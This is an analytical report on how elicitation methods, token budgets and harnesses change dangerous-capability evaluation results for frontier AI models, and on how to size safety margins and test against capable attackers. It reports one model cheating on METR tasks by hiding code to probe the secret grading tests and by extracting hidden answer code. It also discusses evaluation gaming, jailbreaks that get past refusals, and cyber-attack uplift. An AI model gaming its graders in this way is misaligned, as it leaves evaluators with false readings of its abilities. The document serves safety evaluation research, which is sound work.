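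The total gain from several enhancements depends on how well they combine. Two enhancements that are each worth a factor of 5 might together be worth 25 if they correct different weaknesses, but the second may add almost nothing if both correct the same one. Davidson and colleagues found one combination that compounded, though nobody has shown that this is typical. Cleaned data alone was worth a factor of more than 67 on maths benchmarks, and adding a majority vote over many answers raised that to more than 2,000.

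### What larger budgets add

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. More recent models keep improving for much longer, so a token budget that was more than enough in 2024 can now end a test before the model's results level off.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular ran cyber tests with larger token budgets on models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which attackers could easily afford. Testers pay far more in total because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

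The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. If s(b) is the success rate at budget b, then over the range tested

s(b) ≈ s(b₀) + k · log₂(b / b₀),

where b₀ is a starting budget and k is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each. With an alert threshold of 20%, the same model would pass at the smaller budget and trigger the alert at the larger one.

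AISI found the same pattern in longer exercises on practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI later tested it on the ranges.

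Long tasks need large token budgets because an agent has to read and write more to finish them. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best current models complete 80% of the time, known as their time horizon. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase with no change to the models.

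AISI knew that the 2.5-million cap made models look weaker but kept it because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap allows comparisons between models, but the capped figure is the wrong one for deciding whether a model is below a threshold.

Outside cybersecurity, the results vary much more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, comparing each benchmark's usual token budget with a larger one. The last column of the table below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget to make the rows easier to compare.

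| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
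| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench came from a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger barely improved results. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gains differed widely between models.

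Each extra token also adds less accuracy as the token budget grows. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a small open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 competition maths problems. Accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 53.8% at 8,000. The second doubling raised accuracy nearly as much as the first, but the gain per additional token was less than half as large.

At very large budgets, even the gain per doubling falls. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated the quality of their work with Elo, the chess rating system. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Making ten independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the best of ten beats one further attempt with those odds. All four systems kept improving up to the largest budget, but by then a tenfold increase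 gained them less than 400 points. Spending the larger budget on ten separate attempts would therefore have improved the results more than extending a single attempt, as long as someone could tell which attempt was best.

### What a better method adds

Testers can find most of the gain from larger budgets by running the test with more resources, and can extrapolate the curve a little beyond the largest budget they tried. New methods are harder to foresee. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on the buffer-overflow test came from both a new method, the Naptime scaffold, and a larger budget, which allowed repeated attempts.

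The effects of better methods and larger budgets partly overlap, because some methods make a larger budget usable. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. AISI's agents could spend 50 million tokens only because the scaffold used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary.

One way to separate the effects of method and cost is to hold the cost fixed and vary the method. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), testing an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them in one attempt. With a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, they raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

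Part of this gain came from allowing more attempts. The most effective technique was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure to account for what had gone wrong. This requires only one extra step per attempt, and it solved more challenges than the same number of plain repetitions, so the difference is due to the method. A tester who ran only the plain repetitions and reported the best result would have missed the additional gain.

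Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, which anyone with the weights can do. Five passes through these examples improved its results on new challenges. Ten passes made its attempts more alike, so giving it more tries helped less. In another experiment, the same model proposed changes to its own scaffold. Some of the new versions worked better than the original, but the improvement was erratic. None of these methods needed a stronger model or a human expert.

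Method had a much larger effect in September 2026, when ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

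The better run cost about $19,000 and the worse one about $26,000, so higher spending cannot explain the difference. Greater reasoning effort cannot explain it either. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and with reasoning switched off it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter and 35.2% on the Standard harness. Across the games that Astra solved on both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

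OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

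OpenAI trained its models to work with both features and already used them in its own products, so the Standard harness took away something Astra normally relies on. A developer testing its own model would probably not leave these features out, but an outside evaluator using one generic harness for every company's models easily could. On a dangerous-capability test, an error of 37 points would exceed the 20-point margin in the earlier example. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it compares all models under the same conditions, but a safety test needs the harness that produces the model's best performance.

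The two Astra results are informative because only the harness and its settings changed, whereas many comparisons also change the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so a large part of the apparent gap between the models came from the change of harness. Research papers can have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* estimates how much capability a test misses without a good scaffold, but notes that the comparison behind its figure also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

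### Where the gains have shrunk

Some enhancements help newer models less. McFadyen and colleagues gave models a fixed number of tokens, to be used either on one long attempt or across ten shorter ones, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. The benefit was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. The study covered only six models, so these trends are suggestive at best.

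Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, since they were more often right the first time. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought when they repeated their estimates with more recent models. As developers build a technique into training, the model's ordinary score rises and outsiders gain less from applying the technique themselves.

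Long attempts are the major exception. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model could complete rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. If a company reduced its allowance for elicitation in cyber tests because repeated attempts no longer helped much, it would overlook the gains from longer attempts.

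The measured gain can also shrink because a model is already close to the test's maximum score. Astra scores 99.9%, so a better harness can add at most a tenth of a point. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones after completing most of the steps, which leaves little room to measure the effect of a better scaffold. The same scaffold might make a large difference on a harder target.

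### From harmless benchmarks to dangerous tasks

Most of the measurements outside cybersecurity come from harmless tasks. Elicitation could affect results on dangerous tasks quite differently, partly because the gains can depend on feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25 points if the scaffold indicated whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 if it did not.

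Attackers get feedback much faster from an exploit than from a laboratory protocol, so it is reasonable to expect larger budgets to add less in biology than in cybersecurity. Larger budgets added almost nothing on HealthBench, which fits that expectation, but HealthBench tests medical advice, and the scaffold may have suited it badly. The result would be a poor basis for setting a narrow safety margin for biological weapons.

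McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit for the best answer it submitted at any point, even when it received no feedback. On HealthBench in particular, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user without an answer key might well act on the last answer, and so would get only part of the measured ability.

Real targets are also harder to attack than test environments. Wei and colleagues distinguish tasks that an attacker can restart, such as analysing a copy of a program on their own computer, from attacks on a live system, where earlier attempts have lasting effects. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and defenders may notice the activity. Repeated attempts then help much less, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. AISI acknowledges that its cyber ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack some security features.

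These considerations suggest that benchmark gains overstate what an attacker could achieve, but METR gave a reason they might understate it. Developers work hard to make their models good at ordinary programming, so they have probably already found the easy improvements there. They have less reason to optimise a model for tasks that resemble an attack, which may leave more for an outsider to find. METR's small gain of 8 points could therefore underestimate the possible gain in the abilities that matter most.

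Averaging over many benchmarks does not solve the problem. The five gains from larger budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' study average about 5 points, but no single benchmark's gain was close to that. An allowance of 5 points would have been less than half the gain on FrontierMath and many times the gain on HealthBench. Lifland and colleagues had already recommended measuring enhancements directly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and AISI's cyber results are the most substantial evidence of that kind so far.

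## Calculating how large a margin must be

A safety margin is wide enough if a model that has just passed a test cannot reach the capability threshold before its next test. A company can roughly calculate the margin it needs by estimating the effects of further training, better elicitation and measurement error. This calculation is illustrative and is not any company's official method, but it shows which of the three accounts for the largest part of the margin.

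### The formula

Effective compute and time horizon both grow by ratios, so it is easiest to treat each source of error as a factor. Suppose a test puts a model just below the alert threshold, A. If the test can read low by a factor of up to u, the model's ability with today's elicitation methods could be as high as A × u. Further training multiplies that by g before the next test, and new elicitation methods multiply it by e. At worst, the model reaches A × u × g × e before anyone tests it again. To keep this below the capability threshold, T, the margin B = T / A must satisfy

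B ≥ g × e × u.

Each factor is 1 if there is nothing to allow for and larger otherwise. Only readings that are too low count towards u, since a reading that is too high makes the company act early. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log B ≥ log g + log e + log u. This corresponds to adding percentage points when the margin is a test score.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, B = 6 and g = 4, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for e and u together. Even if the test had no error, a single new technique worth 5 times the training compute would bring the total to 4 × 5 = 20, which is more than B. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than that. With such a 5-fold gain, a model still in training would cross the capability threshold after its effective compute had grown by only 20% since the test.

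This assumes the worst case, in which the model was just below the alert threshold, A, when Anthropic tested it, but the margin also fails for most other starting points. With a test at every fourfold increase, the model could be anywhere between A/4 and A at its last test before reaching the alert threshold. If the new technique arrives soon after that test, every model that started above 0.3A passes the capability threshold before its next test, because 0.3A × 4 × 5 = 6A. The range from 0.3A to A covers 87% of the possible starting points on a logarithmic scale.

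A finished model leaves more room for measurement error because g = 1. If a technique multiplies effective compute by five, a sixfold margin still holds as long as the test understated the model's effective compute by less than a factor of 6/5 = 1.2.

Anthropic also planned to retest models in training every three months, which softens this result. For these models, g is the growth over three months if that is less than fourfold. If effective compute grows fourfold in a year, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in three months, leaving 4.2 for e and u. This is still not enough for a fivefold technique. The margin would hold only if the fourfold growth took nearly two years. But the quarterly test would reveal the breach within three months if the testers had adopted the new technique by then.

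The policy also counted known techniques as part of the model's ability, so e only has to cover improvements on the best existing methods. Most of the gains in the survey are measured against a model with no enhancement, so they are too large for this purpose. A fivefold gain over a method already in use is harder to find, but the survey includes an approximately eightfold one.

It came from work on verifiers, which are models that rate candidate solutions to a maths problem. Researchers had trained verifiers on whether the final answer was correct. Training one on human judgements of every reasoning step instead raised the score by 8 percentage points. With the older method, using about 200 times the compute to train a model had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.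 This estimate is rough because it relies on two data points, but it shows that counting known techniques does not guarantee a small e.

Davidson and colleagues add that a company may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use its model and stops them from adding risky enhancements. This reduces e for people who use the model through the company's own service, but not for someone who has stolen the weights.

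### A margin in time horizons

Time horizons allow a fuller calculation because METR publishes its estimates with error ranges. It first establishes how long skilled people take to do each task in its collection, most of which involve software. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

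**Growth.** In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only from 2024. A doubling time of four months, close to the first figure, gives g = 2^(3/4) = 1.7 if the company tests every three months and 2^(6/4) = 2.8 if it tests every six. At 89 days, the corresponding factors are 2.0 and 4.1. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation itself usually takes at least one to two weeks, and two weeks of growth at the four-month rate add about 8%.

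These rates describe successive models from several companies, so they are only a proxy for the rate of one model in training. They also include some gains from elicitation, because METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model. Multiplying by e therefore counts some of those gains twice.

**Measurement error.** METR's error ranges have historically run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, with the result for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max being typical, according to a post by one of the researchers behind the method (METR, 2026). The ranges widen when a model can do most of the available tasks, since only the hardest ones then provide information about its limit. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about 3.4 times the estimate, so u = 3.4.

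| Model | Tasks used | Estimate (hours) | 95% range (hours) | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original 170 | 2.7 | 1.3–5.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original 170 | 4.8 | 1.8–21.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Expanded set of 228 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Expanded set of 228 | At least 16 | 8.5–55 | 3.4 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much the necessary margin shrinks when tests improve. METR cut u from 4.4 to 2.3 by adding tasks, in particular by raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That reduces the margin by a factor of 1.9, slightly more than the factor of 1.7 from testing every three months instead of every six.

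However, the ranges leave out some errors. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper limit of 55 hours is doubtful. In March 2026, it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its earlier figures.

**New elicitation methods.** There is no comparable estimate of e, so its value has to be a guess. When METR moved to different testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, partly because the old scaffold suited it better. That is a factor of 1.5, even though no one was trying to improve elicitation. AISI's sevenfold increase on cyber tasks is less relevant, because a careful tester would have used the larger token budget from the start. A value of e = 2 is a moderate assumption.

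With tests every three months, the margin must then be at least 1.7 × 2 × 3.4, or about 12. With tests every six months, it must be at least about 19. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability threshold is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The company would have to act when a model's horizon reaches 14 hours if it tests every three months, or just under 9 hours if it tests every six. Mythos Preview's estimated horizon is above both levels, although it is only about a tenth of the supposed threshold.

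Multiplying the upper limits is cautious because it assumes that every error reaches its upper limit at once. If the best guess for e is 1.4, with 2 as its upper limit, and errors in e and u are independent, the logarithms of the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The margin for three-monthly tests then falls from about 12 to about 8.5. This raises the alarm to about 20 hours, so Mythos Preview, with an estimate of 16 hours, would not set it off. However, the errors may not be independent, because when a model is too capable for the test tasks, it is hard to measure and its testers are also less likely to notice that their scaffold is holding it back.

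### When the scoring rule decides the result

The statistical range assumes that testers agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) had difficulty with this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

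METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

The upper limit is 3.5 times the estimate under the first rule and about 160 times under the second, which is more than any usable margin can cover. The choice of rule also changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. If the alarm were set at 14 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under both alternatives.

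None of the three rules is clearly right for a safety test. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, so counting it as failure may understate the model's ability. Breaking into a grading system is also a skill that matters, particularly for cyber risk. Fixing the flaws that made cheating possible and running the tasks again would reduce the uncertainty much more than a wider margin would.

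METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion is plausible, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model has moved ahead of the trend, which is the case a margin is meant to cover.

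### How testing effort affects the delay

The formula assumes that a test always notices when a model passes the alert threshold, apart from a known error. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when it may not. They put danger on a single scale and give the tests at each level, y, a sensitivity r(y), which is higher where the tests are better. The overall result is the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated. If the threshold is y* and the model has reached a higher level, yₜ, the chance that testing has still missed the crossing is

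P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from y* to yₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant k and the model is a distance d past the threshold, the chance of a miss is exp(−k × d). It falls as the model gets further past the threshold, because more of the tests apply.

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The paper compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with results corresponding to k = 2 and k = 0.5. The average delay in detecting the crossing is 0.5 steps with the better tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. One step after the crossing, the better tests have a 14% chance of having missed it and the weaker ones 61%. When danger reaches the top of the scale, the chance that the weaker tests have missed the crossing is still just under 10%.

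With an alert threshold, the delay uses up part of the margin. If one step is three months and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows by an extra factor of 1.7 under the weaker tests before anyone acts. The company needs either better tests or a margin 1.7 times as wide.

The placement of tests along the scale also matters. Bova and colleagues suppose that evaluators have few tests for anything above level 6, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 there. The better tests still miss the crossing only about 10% of the time, because they are sensitive just above the threshold, but the weaker tests now miss it 40% of the time. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested region, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. Testing well only above level 6 instead delays detection by about one step. A company therefore needs sensitive tests immediately above its alert threshold,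 and a margin does little good if the only serious tests are at the capability threshold.

The paper also simulates companies that spend less on new tests as competition increases. Early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but once models outgrow those tests, the estimates quickly fall behind. This would be hard to notice because the record would show a run of accurate results.

These numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that there are no false alarms, that every kind of danger fits on one scale, and that an AI system always fails tests above its true level. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, but found it hard to work out r(y) from them. The model can help a company decide where to add tests, but it cannot yet supply a delay for the margin formula.

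### Where the formula breaks down

**Gains differ between tasks.** The formula uses a single value of e, but the same technique can produce very different gains on different tasks, as Davidson and colleagues' estimates show for fine-tuning on cleaned data, alone and with a majority vote.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | With majority vote | Extra factor from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 |
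| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and maths) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

They consider some of these values implausibly high. A huge gain can simply mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test, so matching the technique would take an enormous amount of compute. No single value of e could represent all four rows, and a dangerous task could resemble any of them.

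Time horizons have a similar problem because they average over tasks. METR reports that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can be well below the alert threshold on average and still reliably do the one long task that an attacker needs.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that several enhancements together are usually worth much less than the product of their separate gains. For example, AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another to a one-billion-parameter version of the 2022 programming model, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. All six together were worth about a 6-fold increase in training compute, whereas six independent techniques each worth a 5-fold increase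 would together be worth more than a 15,000-fold increase. Multiplying the separate gains would therefore give a margin too wide to use. A company could avoid this by estimating e for the best combination it expects, instead of multiplying by another factor for every new technique.

**Gains can arrive in jumps.** Suppose a technique that improves the model fivefold appears about once every two years. The margin has to cover the whole jump, and testing more often doesn't make the jump smaller. If a company set e to the average gain, a factor of 1.2 per quarter, its margin would be too small in the quarter when the technique appeared. Gains can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues note that some enhancements only work once a model is large enough. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use tools. A technique that did nothing for the last model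 may therefore greatly improve the next one, and past values of e wouldn't predict this.

**There may be no agreement on where the danger point lies on the scale.** Using the formula requires a value for T, but nobody knows what effective compute or time horizon corresponds to a threshold defined by real-world harm. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged disagreements about which threats to consider, which capabilities matter and how much extra risk is meaningful.

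A software horizon is also a poor guide to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, as a person would. The horizon for laboratory work might differ from both. Training compute misses some gains in capability, because models increasingly improve by using more computing power when they answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* suggests that this may be undermining the assumptions behind legal thresholds based on training compute, such as the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ operations.

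Disagreement about T can easily exceed everything the margin was meant to cover. If one expert says a model becomes dangerous at 3 times today's effective compute and another says 30 times, a sixfold margin below the higher figure puts the alarm at 5 times today's level. By the first expert's estimate, the model would already be dangerous when the alarm sounded.

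## Setting the margin from the strongest known attack

Under the margin formula, a company has to guess how much elicitation will improve after a test. It has less to guess if it has already tried everything that a capable attacker could try today. This suggests that a company should test a model at least as hard as the most capable plausible attacker would, and use the safety margin to cover elicitation stronger than that. An attacker here is anyone who wants to get a dangerous ability out of the model, and an attack is whatever mix of prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning they use to do it.

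Suppose a model scores 30% with a simple scaffold and 50% with the best published scaffold, and the capability threshold corresponds to 70%. A company that tests only with the simple scaffold measures a 40-point margin, but an attacker could immediately use up half of it by switching to the published scaffold. Testing with the better scaffold gives a 20-point margin, all of which remains to cover gains from methods that do not exist yet.

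### Who the attacker is

Many companies already describe an attacker in their capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The descriptions below come from the policy texts METR collected for its survey.

| Company | Less capable attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An expert |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams |
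| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill with a science education | An expert with a PhD-level education |
| Meta | A small cell of low or moderate skill | A well-resourced group of highly skilled people |
| G42 | One person with only introductory biology experience | Not named |

The attacker who can get the most out of a model is not always the one who gains the most from it. A state weapons programme can do far more elicitation than a graduate can, but it also has its own experts, so the same answer from the model may add little to what the programme could already do. Under OpenAI's framework, a harm counts as new only if existing tools could not already produce it at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. A company therefore has to find the strongest plausible attacker for each threshold separately. For example, a threshold about novices calls for the best attack a novice could carry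 out, which is much weaker than the attack needed for a threshold about state programmes.

The person who carries out an attack also doesn't need to have devised it. A biology graduate who could never write a scaffold can download one, along with someone else's jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum describes unsophisticated attackers as people who rely mainly on easily available tools and common jailbreaks. Testers would therefore try far too little if they limited themselves to what the graduate could program, rather than what the graduate could obtain.

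Some risks have no attacker, because the model itself would be acting. The tester then has no attacker's budget or skill level to match and has to estimate what the model could do on its own in well-set-up conditions. A person may still be involved at the start. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing whether models can do harm autonomously includes the case of someone who steals a model's weights, fine-tunes the model and sets it to work.

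### What the attacker can spend

Once a company has named an attacker, it can estimate how much money, skill and time that attacker would put in. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the elicitation effort to what the attacker would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. The alternatives matter because someone who can buy a working exploit for $50,000 has little reason to spend $1 million getting one out of a model.

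METR's protocol sets the minimum computing budget for each task at twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If an expert charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $800 in labour, so the model gets at least $1,600. This rule would have doubled Anthropic's 2023 limit, which only matched the cost of expert labour.

Labour cost is a reasonable guide to how much an attacker would spend when the attacker could hire someone instead. It is a worse guide for a biological weapon, since few qualified people would accept the job at any price. An attacker who can't hire anyone might spend many times the normal cost of the work, and the tester should allow for that.

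The attacker usually has more time. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Someone with access to the released model may have a year or more, and can use every technique that others publish in that time. The developer's advantage is skill, because its staff trained the model and know how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators work closely with these staff to find good elicitation methods and to judge which ones an attacker could realistically use.

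Attackers can also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but weak on implementation, and another with the opposite strengths. Each might fail a test that the two together would pass. Companies typically test one model at a time, so even a very thorough assessment can miss this. Attackers can draw on every other model on the market, including those released after the test.

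### Testing at full strength

A tester who has estimated the attacker's resources starts with a helpful-only model, possibly with some extra fine-tuning for the ability being tested. The Frontier Model Forum considers this realistic even for attackers with few resources, because they can currently often get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. The tested model should otherwise be as close as possible to the one the company plans to release.

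The tester then adds tools and the best available scaffold, because a threshold may assume that the attacker has them. OpenAI judged Astra to be at the Critical level for cyber capabilities "with the right tools and access", and a test without those tools would not have measured that capability.

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation (2024) set out a more detailed procedure. METR wanted a score that reflects what a moderate amount of further work could draw out of a model, without testers having to do all of that work. Testers improve the model and its scaffold on a development set of tasks, then measure the result on a separate test set, so that they don't tune the model to the test tasks.

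At a minimum, the testers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They let it reason step by step and give it a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. METR also suggests comparing the model with its predecessors, because a new model that is noticeably worse than an older one at basic things, such as using tools correctly, probably needs better elicitation.

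Active elicitation also helps outside evaluators, who may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. Fine-tuning and new scaffolds make this gaming harder.

### Sorting the failures

METR's most distinctive suggestion is that testers read the record of each attempt at the tasks the model still fails and decide why the attempt failed.

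METR calls failures spurious if they have nothing to do with ability and are easy to fix. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. The testers must correct all spurious failures, even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success.

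Other failures look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to overcome these on the development set, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.

METR treats a third group of failures as tradeoffs. A model that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens on a long task, and telling it to hurry would fix that failure but cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers can either correct such failures as they appear, or make a reasonable attempt to fix the most important ones on the development set and leave the rest uncorrected.

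These decisions can change a score substantially. If a model solves 16 of 40 tasks, its raw score is 40%. If six of the 24 failures turn out to be spurious, the score rises to 55%, and if the testers also forgive four tradeoffs, it rises to 65%. With an alert threshold of 50%, the model passes only on its raw score.

Someone therefore needs to check how the testers sorted the failures. An attentive person should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure without expertise in the subject. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is. METR suggests that a third party read the records to confirm that the testers classified each remaining failure correctly. If the score drops significantly after the testers exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats this as evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

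The pattern of results provides another check. Success rates should approach 100% on the easiest tasks and fall as tasks get harder, so if a model often fails easy ones, the elicitation may be poor. If repeated attempts at a single task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the task or the scaffold may be faulty. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the testers have fitted their methods too closely to the tasks they practised on.

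METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as it expected. One of its examples of a real limit was the difficulty of compressing everything a model needs to remember from a long task into its context window. Compaction now does much of this. An evaluator who followed the guidelines in 2024 would have correctly counted failures caused by this difficulty as real, but a later scaffold could have turned some of them into successes. The safety margin has to cover such failures.

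At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR would like others to check both claims afterwards, by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the model's later performance with the testers' projections. This gives testers a fairly clear standard, since under METR's protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the result.

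### From the tester's resources to the attacker's

A tester with a month and a fixed budget cannot reproduce everything a better-funded attacker might do, so the last step is to extrapolate. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its assessors to show that researchers with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. OpenAI's framework similarly aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract.

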